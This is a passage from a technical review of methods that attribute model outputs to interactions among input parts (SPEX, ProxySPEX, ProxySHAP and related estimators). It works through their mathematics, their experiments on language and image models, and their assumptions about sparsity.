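with r = 10. They compared SPEX with third-order versions of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, because no question needs more than three sentences. SPEX had the highest score at every number of training masks, and came close to its best score with few of them. In one example with 128 sentences, its most important third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The third-order indices could not be computed at that length, where there are 341,376 possible triples.

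The formula gives no extra credit for finding sentences that work together. Suppose the marked sentences are 1 and 2, and r = 2. A list with {1} and {2} scores 1, although it contains no interaction. A list with {1, 2} and {1, 7} scores 0.75, although its first entry is the correct pair. The 128-sentence example is therefore better evidence about interactions than the average score, but it is only one example.

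Sanchez and Yu raise a related objection in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026), which grades interpretation methods on five levels of evidence and uses the HotpotQA experiment to grade SPEX. They point out that the human annotations only list relevant sentences, while SPEX outputs combinations of them. Agreement with the annotations can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but it cannot verify how the model combines them.

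The annotators marked what a person needs to answer the question, but the model may have used something else. If Llama's answer came from its training, or was a guess based on one sentence, a faithful explanation would disagree with the annotations. To check an interaction, researchers would need to run the model with each sentence removed separately and with both removed, or use a task where they know in advance which parts interact.

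Sanchez and Yu give SPEX partial credit on three levels: basic accuracy and relevance, checks against expert knowledge, and transfer to other tasks. For transfer, they ask for tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, and SPEX has been tested on only a handful. They give it no credit for producing a clear and stable meaning that different users share, or for leading to predictions that new experiments confirm. Yu is also an author of SPEX and ProxySPEX, so the assessment is not independent, though it is unusually critical for one published by a developer. Iterative random forests, the method that scores best in their paper, also comes from Yu's research and inspired the grading scheme.

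### The altered trolley problem

The classic trolley problem asks whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people on the track. Kang and colleagues changed it so that the trolley is heading away from the people, and added that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". They asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The answer is clearly "true", but the model chose "false" 92.1% of the time.

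According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model most towards the wrong answer, while the last sentence, about stretching, helped. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that these words call up the original puzzle, to which the model may be overfitted. This is plausible, but they report no follow-up experiment on GPT-4o mini, such as replacing "trolley" with "tram" to see whether the answer changes.

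Kang and colleagues ran a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence negative individual scores. It also found a third-order interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet", and a negative one between "trolley" and the opening word "A". Accuracy rose to 20.8% when they removed the last sentence, even though it gives another reason not to pull the lever and so should have helped.

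If the second figure also comes from 1,000 attempts, the gain of nine percentage points is more than five times its standard error. The experiment also avoids the problem of half-masked texts, because the puzzle without its last sentence is still an ordinary paragraph. It comes closer than any other evidence for SPEX to the kind of confirmed prediction that Sanchez and Yu ask for.

But the prediction came largely from the scores of single words, so it does not show that the interactions were needed. A Banzhaf regression might have suggested the same deletion. Kang and colleagues also report no control, such as deleting a different sentence. The model still failed in 79% of attempts. The interaction between "A" and "trolley" has no obvious explanation, and the experiment does not show whether it reflects the model's reasoning or its reaction to placeholders.

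### A dog, a basketball and the choice of output

The other case study uses the image model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball." SHAP marked the patches with the dog and the ball as important. SPEX also found positive interactions between dog patches and ball patches, and negative ones between different parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues conclude that the relation between dog and ball is crucial to the model, and that the parts of the dog are partly redundant.

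Both conclusions depend on which number the researchers record. Suppose, as an invented example, that showing the dog raises the probability of the word "dog" from 0.1 to 0.9, showing the ball does the same for "basketball", and neither object affects the other word's probability. The probability of both words together is then 0.01 with neither object, 0.09 with either one and 0.81 with both. The interaction is 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.64, only because the two words' probabilities multiply. The interaction is zero in log-probabilities, which Kang and colleagues used, so their choice rules out this explanation for the positive interactions.

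Log-probabilities can create negative interactions instead, because they cannot rise above zero. For example, two words in a true-or-false question might each add 2 to the difference between the model's raw scores for "true" and "false", starting from 0. The words do not interact when measured by that difference. But the log-probability of "true" is −0.69 with neither word, −0.13 with only one and −0.02 with both, so the interaction is about −0.46. The words look redundant because the answer is already likely once one of them is present. Some of the apparent redundancy between parts of the dog could arise this way.

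For the trolley puzzle, the main text of the SPEX paper describes the value function as the score for "true", while the appendix defines it as the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". The appendix's version equals the difference between the raw scores and avoids this effect.

A single case can show that a method can find a pattern others miss, and it can suggest an experiment, but it doesn't establish how often the patterns are correct, particularly when the researchers choose which cases to present. Kang and colleagues themselves warn against overinterpreting SPEX's output.

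### Reading the list

SPEX's surrogate for a review of 256 to 511 words contains about 100 terms on average. Many of these terms may share words, and converting them to AND coefficients, which are easier to read, may lengthen the list. The case-study figures avoid this difficulty by showing only a few of the strongest interactions.

Kang and colleagues say that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow, that text and images need different displays, and that both the displays and the processing behind them need improvement. Sanchez and Yu find that complex combinations of words remain hard even for researchers to interpret and do not match existing sources of knowledge. None of the SPEX experiments tested whether people understand a model better, or predict its answers more accurately, after seeing the list of interactions. A high R² does not show that they do, because the surrogate can be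 accurate as a whole while a reader misunderstands the few terms displayed.

### Small models and few outside tests

The language models in these experiments are all small, from 2024 or earlier, or both. A larger model might combine more parts of a text, which would make the coefficients less sparse, or might handle missing words better. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger. All the answers were short, since the prompts for HotpotQA and DROP asked the model to be as brief as possible. Long answers would be harder to represent by a single number.

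Almost all the evidence that SPEX works on language models still comes from the group that built it. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) independently compared several methods on 54 datasets, some involving language and image models, but they tested ProxySPEX and not SPEX. Butler and colleagues compared SPEX with ProxySPEX, but they include most of SPEX's developers. Sanchez and Yu's assessment relies on published results.

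## ProxySPEX: using boosted trees to need fewer evaluations

With its usual settings, SPEX takes 31,488 evaluations for an input of 100 parts. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX reaches the same R² with about a tenth as many. This reduction depends on an additional assumption they call hierarchy, which is that a large parity coefficient on a set usually comes with large coefficients on its subsets. If this holds, an algorithm that has found the pair {1, 2} can look for triples that contain it instead of searching all triples.

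### Measuring hierarchy

The main measure of hierarchy is the direct subset rate, which is computed from the k sets with the largest parity coefficients. Each set's score is the fraction of the subsets formed by removing one member that are also among these k sets. The rate is the average score. The empty set has no members to remove, so its score counts as 1.

Butler and colleagues give an example with k = 4 and the list ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The sets {1} and {2} each have a share of 1, because removing their only member leaves the empty set, which is on the list. The set {1, 3} has a share of 1/2, because removing 3 leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not. The empty set counts as 1, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

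They measured the rate on 20 samples from two tasks, judging film reviews and matching photographs with captions. It was above 80% across different values of k. Nearly 100% of the sets could be built up from the empty set by adding one member at a time without leaving the list, as {1, 3} can in the example. The share of sets with *all* their subsets on the list was lower and fell somewhat as k grew.

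Part of the high rate is automatic, because any set containing just one part has a share of 1 if the empty set is on the list. If 70 of the 100 largest coefficients belonged to single parts, the rate would be at least 71% even if none of the larger sets had a subset on the list. A separate rate for sets of two or more parts would be more informative, but Butler and colleagues do not report one.

The rate also covers only the coefficients that SPEX recovered. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on each sample until its R² exceeded 0.9, so up to a tenth of the variance could come from coefficients it missed. Since SPEX's decoder tolerates fewer errors for larger sets, these may well include isolated high-order interactions. However, SPEX does not use subsets to find larger sets, so its search does not create the hierarchy.

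The parity basis itself also tends to produce hierarchy, because it spreads an AND coefficient evenly over all the subsets of its set. A model whose output changes only when five particular words are all present therefore has a perfect hierarchy, even though no smaller group of those words has any effect without the rest. So we learn less from this finding about how a model builds up meaning than the word "hierarchy" suggests, but ProxySPEX only needs the parity coefficients to be hierarchical.

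### Fitting the trees

ProxySPEX replaces SPEX's coded masks with random ones that keep or remove each part with equal probability. It can therefore use any number of masks, so a user who wants a better fit can add to the existing ones, whereas SPEX needs a mostly new set.

The algorithm then trains a proxy model, made of gradient boosted trees, on the masks and outputs. A decision tree splits the masks into those that keep a certain part and those that remove it, splits each group again by another part, and predicts the average output in each final group, or leaf. Boosting fits one tree, subtracts a fraction of its predictions from the outputs, fits the next tree to what remains, and continues for hundreds or thousands of trees.

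ProxySPEX chooses the settings by five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting the trees to four fifths of the masks, testing them on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. Butler and colleagues tried 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees, a depth limit of three, five or none, and two learning rates (the fraction subtracted at each step).

Butler and colleagues also compared boosted trees with a neural network, a LASSO regression and a random forest, which averages many trees grown separately. On the film reviews and on an artificial function with a complete hierarchy, the boosted trees were much more accurate than the others. They attribute the advantage over random forests to how boosting handles sums. Each tree in a forest must approximate the whole function, whereas each boosted tree fits only the error left by the earlier trees, so different trees can represent different interactions.

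### Reading coefficients off a tree

The next step converts the trees into parity coefficients, using an algorithm that Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause published in 2024. The conversion is exact and requires no further model evaluations. It works upwards from the leaves. A leaf that predicts c has only one coefficient, c on the empty set. At a split on part i, let A(T) be the coefficients of the branch for masks that remove i, and B(T) those of the branch for masks that keep it. For every set T in either branch, the combined coefficients are

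F(T) = (A(T) + B(T)) / 2

F(T ∪ {i}) = (A(T) − B(T)) / 2

For example, a tree might output 4 if a mask keeps both part 1 and part 2, and 0 otherwise. It splits first on part 1. Masks that remove part 1 go to a leaf with value 0. The rest go to a split on part 2, where the leaf value is 4 if the mask keeps part 2 and 0 if it doesn't.

The lower split has the coefficients (0 + 4)/2 = 2 on the empty set and (0 − 4)/2 = −2 on {2}. At the upper split, every A(T) is 0, so the results are:

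| Set | Calculation | Parity coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0 + 2)/2 | 1 |
| {1} | (0 − 2)/2 | −1 |
| {2} | (0 − 2)/2 | −1 |
| {1, 2} | (0 + 2)/2 | 1 |

When the mask keeps both parts, the two middle terms change sign and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, as it should be. When it keeps only one part, the terms cancel.

For an ensemble, the algorithm converts each tree separately and adds up the coefficients. A tree of depth d has at most 4^d coefficients, which is 64 for depth three and 1,024 for depth five. It cannot contain an interaction of more than d parts, so tree depth limits the order of interactions ProxySPEX can find.

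A thousand trees can produce too many coefficients to read, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. On the reviews and the captioned photographs, about 200 were enough to match the R² of the full list. An optional last step refits these coefficients by regression on the original masks and outputs. ProxySPEX uses the new values only if they lower the cross-validation error.

### Finding the best set to remove

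One cannot read directly from a list of coefficients which r parts to remove for the largest change in output, because interactions make the effect of removing one part depend on which others are gone. With single-feature scores, one can take the r parts with the largest scores.

Suppose a surrogate has AND coefficients of 3 for part 1, 3 for part 2, −3 for the two together, 2 for part 3 and 0.5 for part 4. Parts 1 and 2 are redundant, since either one alone contributes the full 3. The best weighted sum of single parts gives the four parts scores of 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 0.5, so someone using these scores to choose the two parts whose removal lowers the output most would pick part 3 and one of the redundant parts. Removing those lowers the output by only 2, while removing both redundant parts lowers it by 3.

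Butler and colleagues find such sets with an integer program, a type of optimisation problem for which good general-purpose solvers exist. They convert the surrogate to AND coefficients and give each term a variable that is 1 if the mask keeps all its parts and 0 otherwise. In the example, the program is to minimise

3y₁ + 3y₂ − 3y₁₂ + 2y₃ + 0.5y₄

subject to

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ = 2

y₁₂ ≤ y₁ and y₁₂ ≤ y₂

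y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + y₁₂

The first condition keeps two of the four parts. The second keeps the −3 out of the total when part 1 or part 2 is missing. The third forces y₁₂ to be 1 when both are present, which matters if the solver is maximising. The solution keeps parts 3 and 4, with an output of 2.5. Solving the problem once as a minimisation and once as a maximisation gives the largest change in either direction.

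Integer programs can take very long to solve, but these have few terms because the surrogate is sparse. Butler and colleagues say that solving them takes negligible time compared with running the language model and fitting the trees. However, the solution is optimal only for the surrogate, and the language model may respond differently.

### Accuracy for a given number of masks

The main experiments use four collections:

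- 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, judged by DistilBERT
- 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences
- 50 DROP questions with 256 to 512 words
- 50 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, with 48 image patches and the words of the caption as parts (60 to 85 in total), matched by a version of CLIP

The paper contradicts itself about which models answered the questions. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix names a compressed version of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both. A revised version has the same contradiction, so these results do not reliably show how the method performs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

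For an input of n parts, each method received α·n·log₂ n masks, with α = 2, 4, 6 or 8. Butler and colleagues chose this formula by a loose analogy with the theory of recovering sparse signals, assuming that the number of important coefficients grows in proportion to n. It gives the following numbers, next to SPEX's usual design with b = 8:

| Parts | α = 2 | α = 8 | SPEX, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
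| 75 | 934 | 3,737 | 27,648 |
| 100 | 1,329 | 5,315 | 31,488 |
| 400 | 6,915 | 27,660 | 35,328 |
| 1,000 | 19,932 | 79,726 | 43,008 |

With these masks, ProxySPEX's average R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of the LASSO, which fits only the effects of single parts. As α grew, the LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that the difference comes from interactions. SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only for large α. On an input of 75 parts, even α = 8 allows only about 32 bins per matrix, whereas SPEX normally uses 256.

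The claim of ten times fewer evaluations comes from comparing how many masks ProxySPEX and SPEX need to reach the same R² on the reviews and the photographs. With the α·n·log₂ n rule, however, the number of evaluations grows faster than in SPEX's design, so ProxySPEX can use more evaluations on long inputs. For 1,000 parts with α = 8, it uses nearly twice as many. The algorithm does not require this rule, but Butler and colleagues did not test inputs of that length.

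Running time fell by a smaller factor than the number of evaluations, about three on the reviews and five on the photographs. For the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster because its decoding takes less time than fitting thousands of trees with cross-validation. The longer each evaluation takes, the closer the saving in time should come to the saving in evaluations.

Butler and colleagues also repeated the removal test from the SPEX experiments, with α = 8 and the integer program choosing which parts to remove. Removing the parts ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO selected. SPEX beat the LASSO only on the reviews. DROP's inputs are just as long, so the number of masks alone does not explain why SPEX did worse on DROP.

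### Interactions between training images

With random masks, ProxySPEX can also use data others have already collected. Butler and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, treating 50,000 training images as the parts. For a given test image, f(S) is the raw score that a model trained only on the images in S gives the correct class, minus its highest raw score for a wrong class.

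Ilyas and colleagues had trained 300,000 such models for an earlier study, each on a random half of the images. Each trained model gives an f(S) for every test image, so the same masks could be used for all the test images. Butler and colleagues analysed 60 test images, six per class. The number of masks corresponds to α ≈ 0.38, far below the range in the text experiments.

The ProxySPEX paper looked for two kinds of interaction between training images. Images are redundant if their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as with near-duplicates, and synergistic if it is larger. The sign of the AND coefficient alone cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy, because images of the test image's class tend to raise f and images of other classes tend to lower it. If all the images in the set are from the test image's class, a positive coefficient counts as synergy and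 a negative one as redundancy. If the set includes an image from another class, the reverse holds.

The redundant pairs in the published pictures look alike and resemble the test image. The synergistic pairs are harder to judge. Butler and colleagues call their definition a heuristic and point out a supposedly synergistic pair of bird images that is actually redundant. They attribute this to strong higher-order interactions involving the same images.

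Using AND coefficients makes such errors likely. A pair's AND coefficient describes what happens when all other parts are absent, which here means a model trained on just two photographs. The surrogate learned only from models trained on about 25,000 photographs, so the coefficient extrapolates far beyond that data. The Banzhaf interaction would suit the data better because it averages over random sets of the other photographs.

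Butler and colleagues give no R² for this study and did not retrain models without the selected pairs to confirm the interactions. The study shows that the method can run with 50,000 parts, but the only evidence that it finds the right interactions at that size is a set of pictures that look plausible.

### Interactions without subsets

ProxySPEX does poorly when hierarchy is absent. Butler and colleagues showed this with a function built from ten parity terms on random sets of five parts, with no terms on any smaller set. The boosted trees fitted it badly.

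This happens because trees are greedy, meaning that they always take the split that most reduces the squared error at that moment. With random masks, a first split on part i reduces the mean squared error by F({i})². In the two-part tree above, F({1}) = −1, so the first split reduces it by 1. Among the masks that keep part 1, the average output is 0 without part 2 and 4 with it, so splitting those masks on part 2 reduces their mean squared error by 4. The tree therefore finds the pair by first splitting on part 1, which reduces the error because F({1}) is nonzero.

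Suppose the only coefficient is F({1, 2}) = 1. The output is 1 if the mask keeps both parts or neither, and −1 if it keeps one. Splitting on part 1 produces two groups that both average 0, so the split has zero gain, just like a split on an irrelevant part. A tree could detect the interaction only after making this split.

With a parity term on five parts, a tree gains nothing until it has already split on four of them along the same path. If there are 100 parts and the early splits are effectively random, four splits will all be on parts in the term about once in 780,000 attempts. More masks reduce the noise in the averages, but the gain from these early splits is still zero.

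SPEX does not have this weakness, because its decoder identifies the members of a set from sign changes without first finding a subset. The ten terms would also be easy for SPEX to recover. With 256 bins, most terms would be alone in their bins, and with no small coefficients to add noise, every sign would be correct. These claims follow from the algorithm rather than from a measurement, because Butler and colleagues did not include SPEX in this test.

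A failure on this scale is easy to notice because the surrogate's R² on new masks is low. A single isolated interaction in an otherwise hierarchical function is more dangerous. If the surrogate misses one that accounts for 2% of the variance, its R² might be 0.88 instead of 0.90, and the output would not show what is missing.

### Better extraction and bias correction

The most direct successor is ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026. It also fits boosted trees to masked outputs but calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from the leaves, without parity coefficients. For the Banzhaf interaction of a set T, a leaf with prediction c contributes

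c · (−1)^u / 2^(m − |T|)

if all members of T are among the m parts on the path to that leaf, and nothing otherwise. Here u is the number of T's members that the path requires a mask to remove. In the two-part tree, only the leaf with value 4 contributes. It gives 4/2⁰ = 4 for the pair and 4/2¹ = 2 for each single part, the same as converting the parity coefficients.

This avoids the growth with 4^d, so deep trees become practical. Thies and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2 to more than 10,000 times for this step, except for some third-order interactions in trees of depth three. The total time changes much less when the model itself is slow to run.

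The second change addresses bias. ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, so if the trees cannot represent the model exactly, errors may remain no matter how many masks are used. ProxySHAP can also estimate the interactions of the residual, which is f minus the trees' prediction, and add them to the trees' interactions. The estimates are weighted averages of the residuals over the same masks. If every possible mask is used, the corrected result is exact.

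With fewer masks, the correction is noisy and can make the estimates worse. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks, where n is the number of parts. With 100 parts, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for inputs of fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1). In their tests on tabular data, it improved pairwise Shapley interactions for up to 90 features given enough masks, but made third-order estimates worse above 30 features even with many masks. On CLIP, it did not help and took about ten times as long.

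Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX. The results provide little evidence about language models, because only one of the datasets is text, film reviews with 14 parts. Another 46 are tables, and in 24 of these the model under study was an ensemble of boosted trees, which favours any method with a tree proxy. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other types of model.

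Thies and colleagues also turned off ProxySPEX's search for good tree settings in the comparison, so that all the methods would have the same trees. Much of the remaining difference came from discarding small coefficients. ProxySPEX kept enough coefficients to cover 95% of the sum of their squares, and as this threshold was raised, its estimates approached those of ProxySHAP. Discarding terms is necessary to get a short, readable list, but not to score chosen pairs accurately.

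### Other proxies for single scores

Several other methods from 2026 use a proxy but return only one score per part. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses ProxySPEX to select terms for a regression. Shapley values depend only on parity coefficients of odd order, so its method, OddSHAP, keeps only those. OddSHAP evaluates each mask and its complement, which keeps exactly the parts that the first mask removes. Even-order terms have the same sign on both masks, so taking half the difference between the two outputs removes them.

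OddSHAP's estimates approach the true Shapley values as the number of masks approaches the full 2ⁿ, unlike the plain proxy's. On eight datasets, with about 100 masks per part, OddSHAP had an average rank of 1.5 among 11 methods, compared with 5.0 for the uncorrected tree proxy. However, its calculation omits pairs, the interactions people most often look for.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trees with a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It can therefore choose the pair of complementary masks that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Butler and colleagues had suggested combining a proxy with adaptive masks in future research. Choosing the masks takes time, but the method was more accurate than non-adaptive ones for the same total time when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few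 thousand evaluations were enough. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) uses boosted trees to divide credit among contributors of training data for image generators.

### Software

The open-source Python package shapiq includes SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP. Version 1.3.0 added SPEX in June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shapiq*. Several of ProxySHAP's developers also work on shapiq, and their comparison used shapiq's version of ProxySPEX.

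That version differs from the published algorithm in a few ways. It keeps the largest coefficients until they account for 95% of the sum of squares, instead of keeping a fixed number. It also refits them whenever the trees yield more coefficients than there are parts, without checking whether refitting lowers the cross-validation error. By default it returns interactions only up to order two, so anyone looking for triples has to raise the limit.

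If the package for boosted trees is not installed, shapiq issues a warning and fits a single decision tree instead. It still returns a list of interactions, but the results may be less accurate because ProxySPEX's accuracy depends on boosting.

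## How sparse the interactions in neural networks are

Every method described so far relies on the interactions in a network having some simple structure, and the literature often calls this structure "sparsity". The word can cover four different assumptions:

- Few coefficients: a small number of coefficients accounts for most of the variation in the output.
- Low order: the large coefficients belong to small sets.
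- Noise-like remainder: the other coefficients are small and have unrelated signs, so they largely cancel when a bin adds them up.
- Hierarchy: large coefficients on large sets come with large coefficients on their subsets.

A function can satisfy one and violate another. A single parity term on 50 parts is one coefficient, but of order 50. A function in which all 4,950 pairs of 100 parts matter equally has order two but is not sparse. The methods also need different combinations:

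| Method | Few coefficients | Low order | Remainder | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | in the AND basis | only to save evaluations | zero, or Gaussian noise in the bins | no |
| PASMT, FASMT | in the AND basis | yes | exactly zero | no |
| SPEX | in the parity basis | up to about five | must act like noise | no |
| ProxySPEX | in the parity basis | up to the depth of the trees | small enough to average out | yes |
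| LASSO on a list of candidates | in the basis of the list | yes, to keep the list short | small enough to average out | no |

### One interaction in two bases

If the only interaction is an AND coefficient a on a set T of d parts, its parity coefficients are

F(R) = (−1)^|R| · a / 2^d, for every subset R of T

An AND of three parts therefore becomes eight parity coefficients of size a/8, and an AND of five becomes 32 of size a/32. In the other direction, a parity coefficient c on T becomes

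a(R) = (−2)^|R| · c, for every subset R of T

A parity of three parts with coefficient c becomes eight AND coefficients (c, three of −2c, three of 4c and one of −8c). A parity of five parts becomes 32, and the largest in magnitude is −32c. Converting an AND of the same number of parts to parities gives just as many coefficients, but they are all equal in magnitude.

The amount of computation needed depends on the method. The table assumes 100 parts. For SPEX, it also assumes 256 bins and a remainder with 20% of the variance, as in the earlier example of hard decoding.

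| | AND of 3 | AND of 5 | Parity of 3 | Parity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND coefficients | 1 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
| Parity coefficients | 8 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| FASMT: evaluations, without constants | 15 | 22 | usually fails | usually fails |
| SPEX: share of variance needed for a 5% rate of wrong signs | 1.5% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ProxySPEX: share of the interaction's variance gained by a tree's first split | 14% | 3% | 0 | 0 |

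FASMT fails on parities because their AND coefficients cancel. If a pool contains two of the three members of a parity, removing it doesn't change the term's sign, so the output stays the same and FASMT detects no interaction involving the pool.

SPEX can find an AND of five parts only if it is strong, because each of the AND's 32 parity coefficients has to stand out from the remainder individually. When the AND accounts for 6.6% of the output's variance, keeping all five parts changes the output by about 1.5 standard deviations. Even at that strength, hard decoding finds the coefficient on all five parts in a given bin only 13% of the time.

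A tree can in principle find an AND of five parts, but its first split removes only 1/31 of the interaction's variance. It also has few examples of the interaction to learn from, because only one random mask in 32 keeps all five parts, or about 42 of the 1,329 masks that ProxySPEX uses for 100 parts at α = 2.

For higher-order interactions, the choice of basis determines whether a method can work at all. In the metabolic networks that Erginbas and colleagues reconstructed, a reaction among 75 compounds has one nonzero coefficient in the AND basis but about 4 × 10²² in the parity basis.

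The conversion also makes it harder to interpret evidence of low order. The best surrogate with terms up to a given order is the same in both bases, since ANDs and parities up to that order can express the same functions. For a single AND of five parts, such a surrogate reaches these values of R² on random masks:

| Terms up to order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

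A surrogate with no interaction above order three can thus score 0.81 on a function that consists entirely of a five-way interaction.

### Evidence from complete sets of masks

The most direct way to test sparsity is to evaluate every mask. In their 2024 paper on SMT, Kang and colleagues did this for inputs with about 20 parts: ten patients for the breast-cancer model, ten film reviews of 17 to 19 words and ten passages of 15 sentences. In all three, R² approached 1 with a few thousand AND coefficients, out of as many as a million.

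Finding the best K AND terms would mean comparing a vast number of combinations, so Kang and colleagues took the K terms of lowest order instead, broke ties at random and fitted all their coefficients by least squares. With 20 parts, there are 1,351 terms of order three or less and 6,196 of order four or less, so a few thousand terms include every term up to order three and some of order four. The result is good evidence that the functions are low-order, but it sets only an upper limit on the number of coefficients that matter, because many of the fitted ones could be close to zero.

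A few thousand terms is also a sizeable fraction of the 32,768 possible terms for the 15-sentence passages. The breast-cancer model is weak evidence about neural networks because it is an ensemble of boosted trees, whose depth limits the order of the model's interactions.

The SPEX experiments provide a second measurement. On short inputs, Kang and colleagues fitted Faith-Banzhaf indices up to order four. These give the best surrogate of each order under random masks, apart from estimation error:

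| Text | Parts | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | | |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |

In the sentiment model, interactions of four or more words account for at most about 2% of the variance on reviews of up to 31 words, so the model is clearly low-order. The question-answering model is not low-order, because about 16% of its variance on the shortest HotpotQA inputs remains unexplained after including every set of up to four sentences. Estimation error should account for little of that 16%, since the fit used thousands of masks and had at most 1,941 terms.

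High-order interactions are a problem for SPEX, which cannot reliably decode sets of more than five parts at its usual setting of t = 5. Some of these interactions may come from the value function, because using log-probabilities can itself create interactions. A different score for the same model could have lower-order interactions.

### Why SPEX finds fewer terms in longer texts

No one can evaluate every mask of a long text, so the evidence there comes from the surrogates. These are the average numbers of coefficients that SPEX recovered from the film reviews, with 256 bins at every length:

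| Words | Coefficients recovered | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 369.9 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 208.7 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 149.7 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 118.4 | 0.87 |
| 128–255 | 113.5 | 0.82 |
| 256–511 | 100.4 | 0.76 |
| 512–1,023 | 86.1 | 0.73 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 81.7 | 0.71 |

Kang and colleagues point out that, for reviews of 128 words or more, the surrogate has fewer terms than the review has words, yet is much more faithful than a linear fit. This is evidence of sparsity in one sense, because about 82 terms explain 71% of the variance on held-out masks, regardless of how the decoder works.

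The number of recovered terms and R² fall together as the text grows, as we would expect if SPEX were missing more coefficients. The fall in terms therefore doesn't show that the model's function becomes simpler. If the 29% of variance left unexplained in the longest reviews is spread evenly over the bins, the same calculation as before gives a threshold of about 0.3% of the variance for a coefficient to keep its rate of wrong signs at 5%. The 82 recovered terms average 0.9% each. Single words explain about 59% of the variance in these reviews, or about 0.04% per word in a text of 1,500 words. A word of average influence is therefore far too weak for SPEX to detect, and the more words share the variance, the fewer of them it can find.

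The missing 29% could consist of 2,900 coefficients with 0.01% of the variance each, or of a million much smaller ones. With 256 bins, SPEX would find almost none of them in either case, because even 2,900 coefficients would average about 11 per bin.

Some evidence suggests that part of the missing variance is recoverable. To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on reviews of 256 to 512 words until R² exceeded 0.9, whereas Kang and colleagues reached an average of 0.76 at that length with the same type of model. The two groups may have used different reviews, but the comparison suggests that 256 bins were too few. Butler and colleagues also found that R² rose steadily as they kept more of the recovered coefficients, which suggests that the coefficients shrink gradually, with no clear gap between a few large ones and many negligible ones.

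The number of coefficients SPEX finds also depends on the decoder's limits, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that an input is simple. In the question-answering experiments, SPEX found 108 coefficients on average for HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences. For DROP's arithmetic passages of 512 to 1,023 words, it found only 36, the fewest in the whole experiment, and its R² was 0.55.

ProxySPEX's finding that about 200 coefficients are enough has a similar weakness, because it only shows that the boosted trees are sparse. It leaves out whatever the trees did not learn from the language model.

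### When small coefficients do not act like noise

SPEX treats the small coefficients in a bin as noise, which assumes that they have no common pattern. This assumption can fail even if each coefficient is tiny.

A uniform reaction to placeholders, for example, could give all 79,800 pairs of words in a 400-word review the same small coefficient. Suppose this coefficient is positive and the pairs together account for 0.1% of the variance. Each of the 256 bins then contains about 312 of these pairs. Because they all have the same sign, they add 0.035 to the bin's sum, in units of the output's standard deviation, compared with typically about 0.002 if their signs were random. If the bin also contains a large coefficient of −0.03, its unshifted sum is positive. Under the shifts, about half of the pairs change sign and their contributions nearly cancel, so nearly every ratio has the wrong sign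 and the decoder misses the large coefficient.

This error comes from the mask that removes everything. Every unshifted batch includes this mask, and the batch's bin sums always add up to f(none), the model's output on the completely masked text. If this output is far from the model's usual range and a few large coefficients do not explain the difference, the excess spreads over all the bins. Choosing new random groups does not help, because their unshifted batches also include this mask. A user can check for the problem by comparing f(none) with the outputs on half-masked texts.

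### What theory says about sparse and low-order networks

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a trained network has relatively few significant AND interactions if three conditions hold:

1. The network has no interactions above some order M, which is smaller than the number of inputs.
2. On average, its output rises as more of the input is visible.
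3. Its confidence does not drop much when part of the input is hidden.

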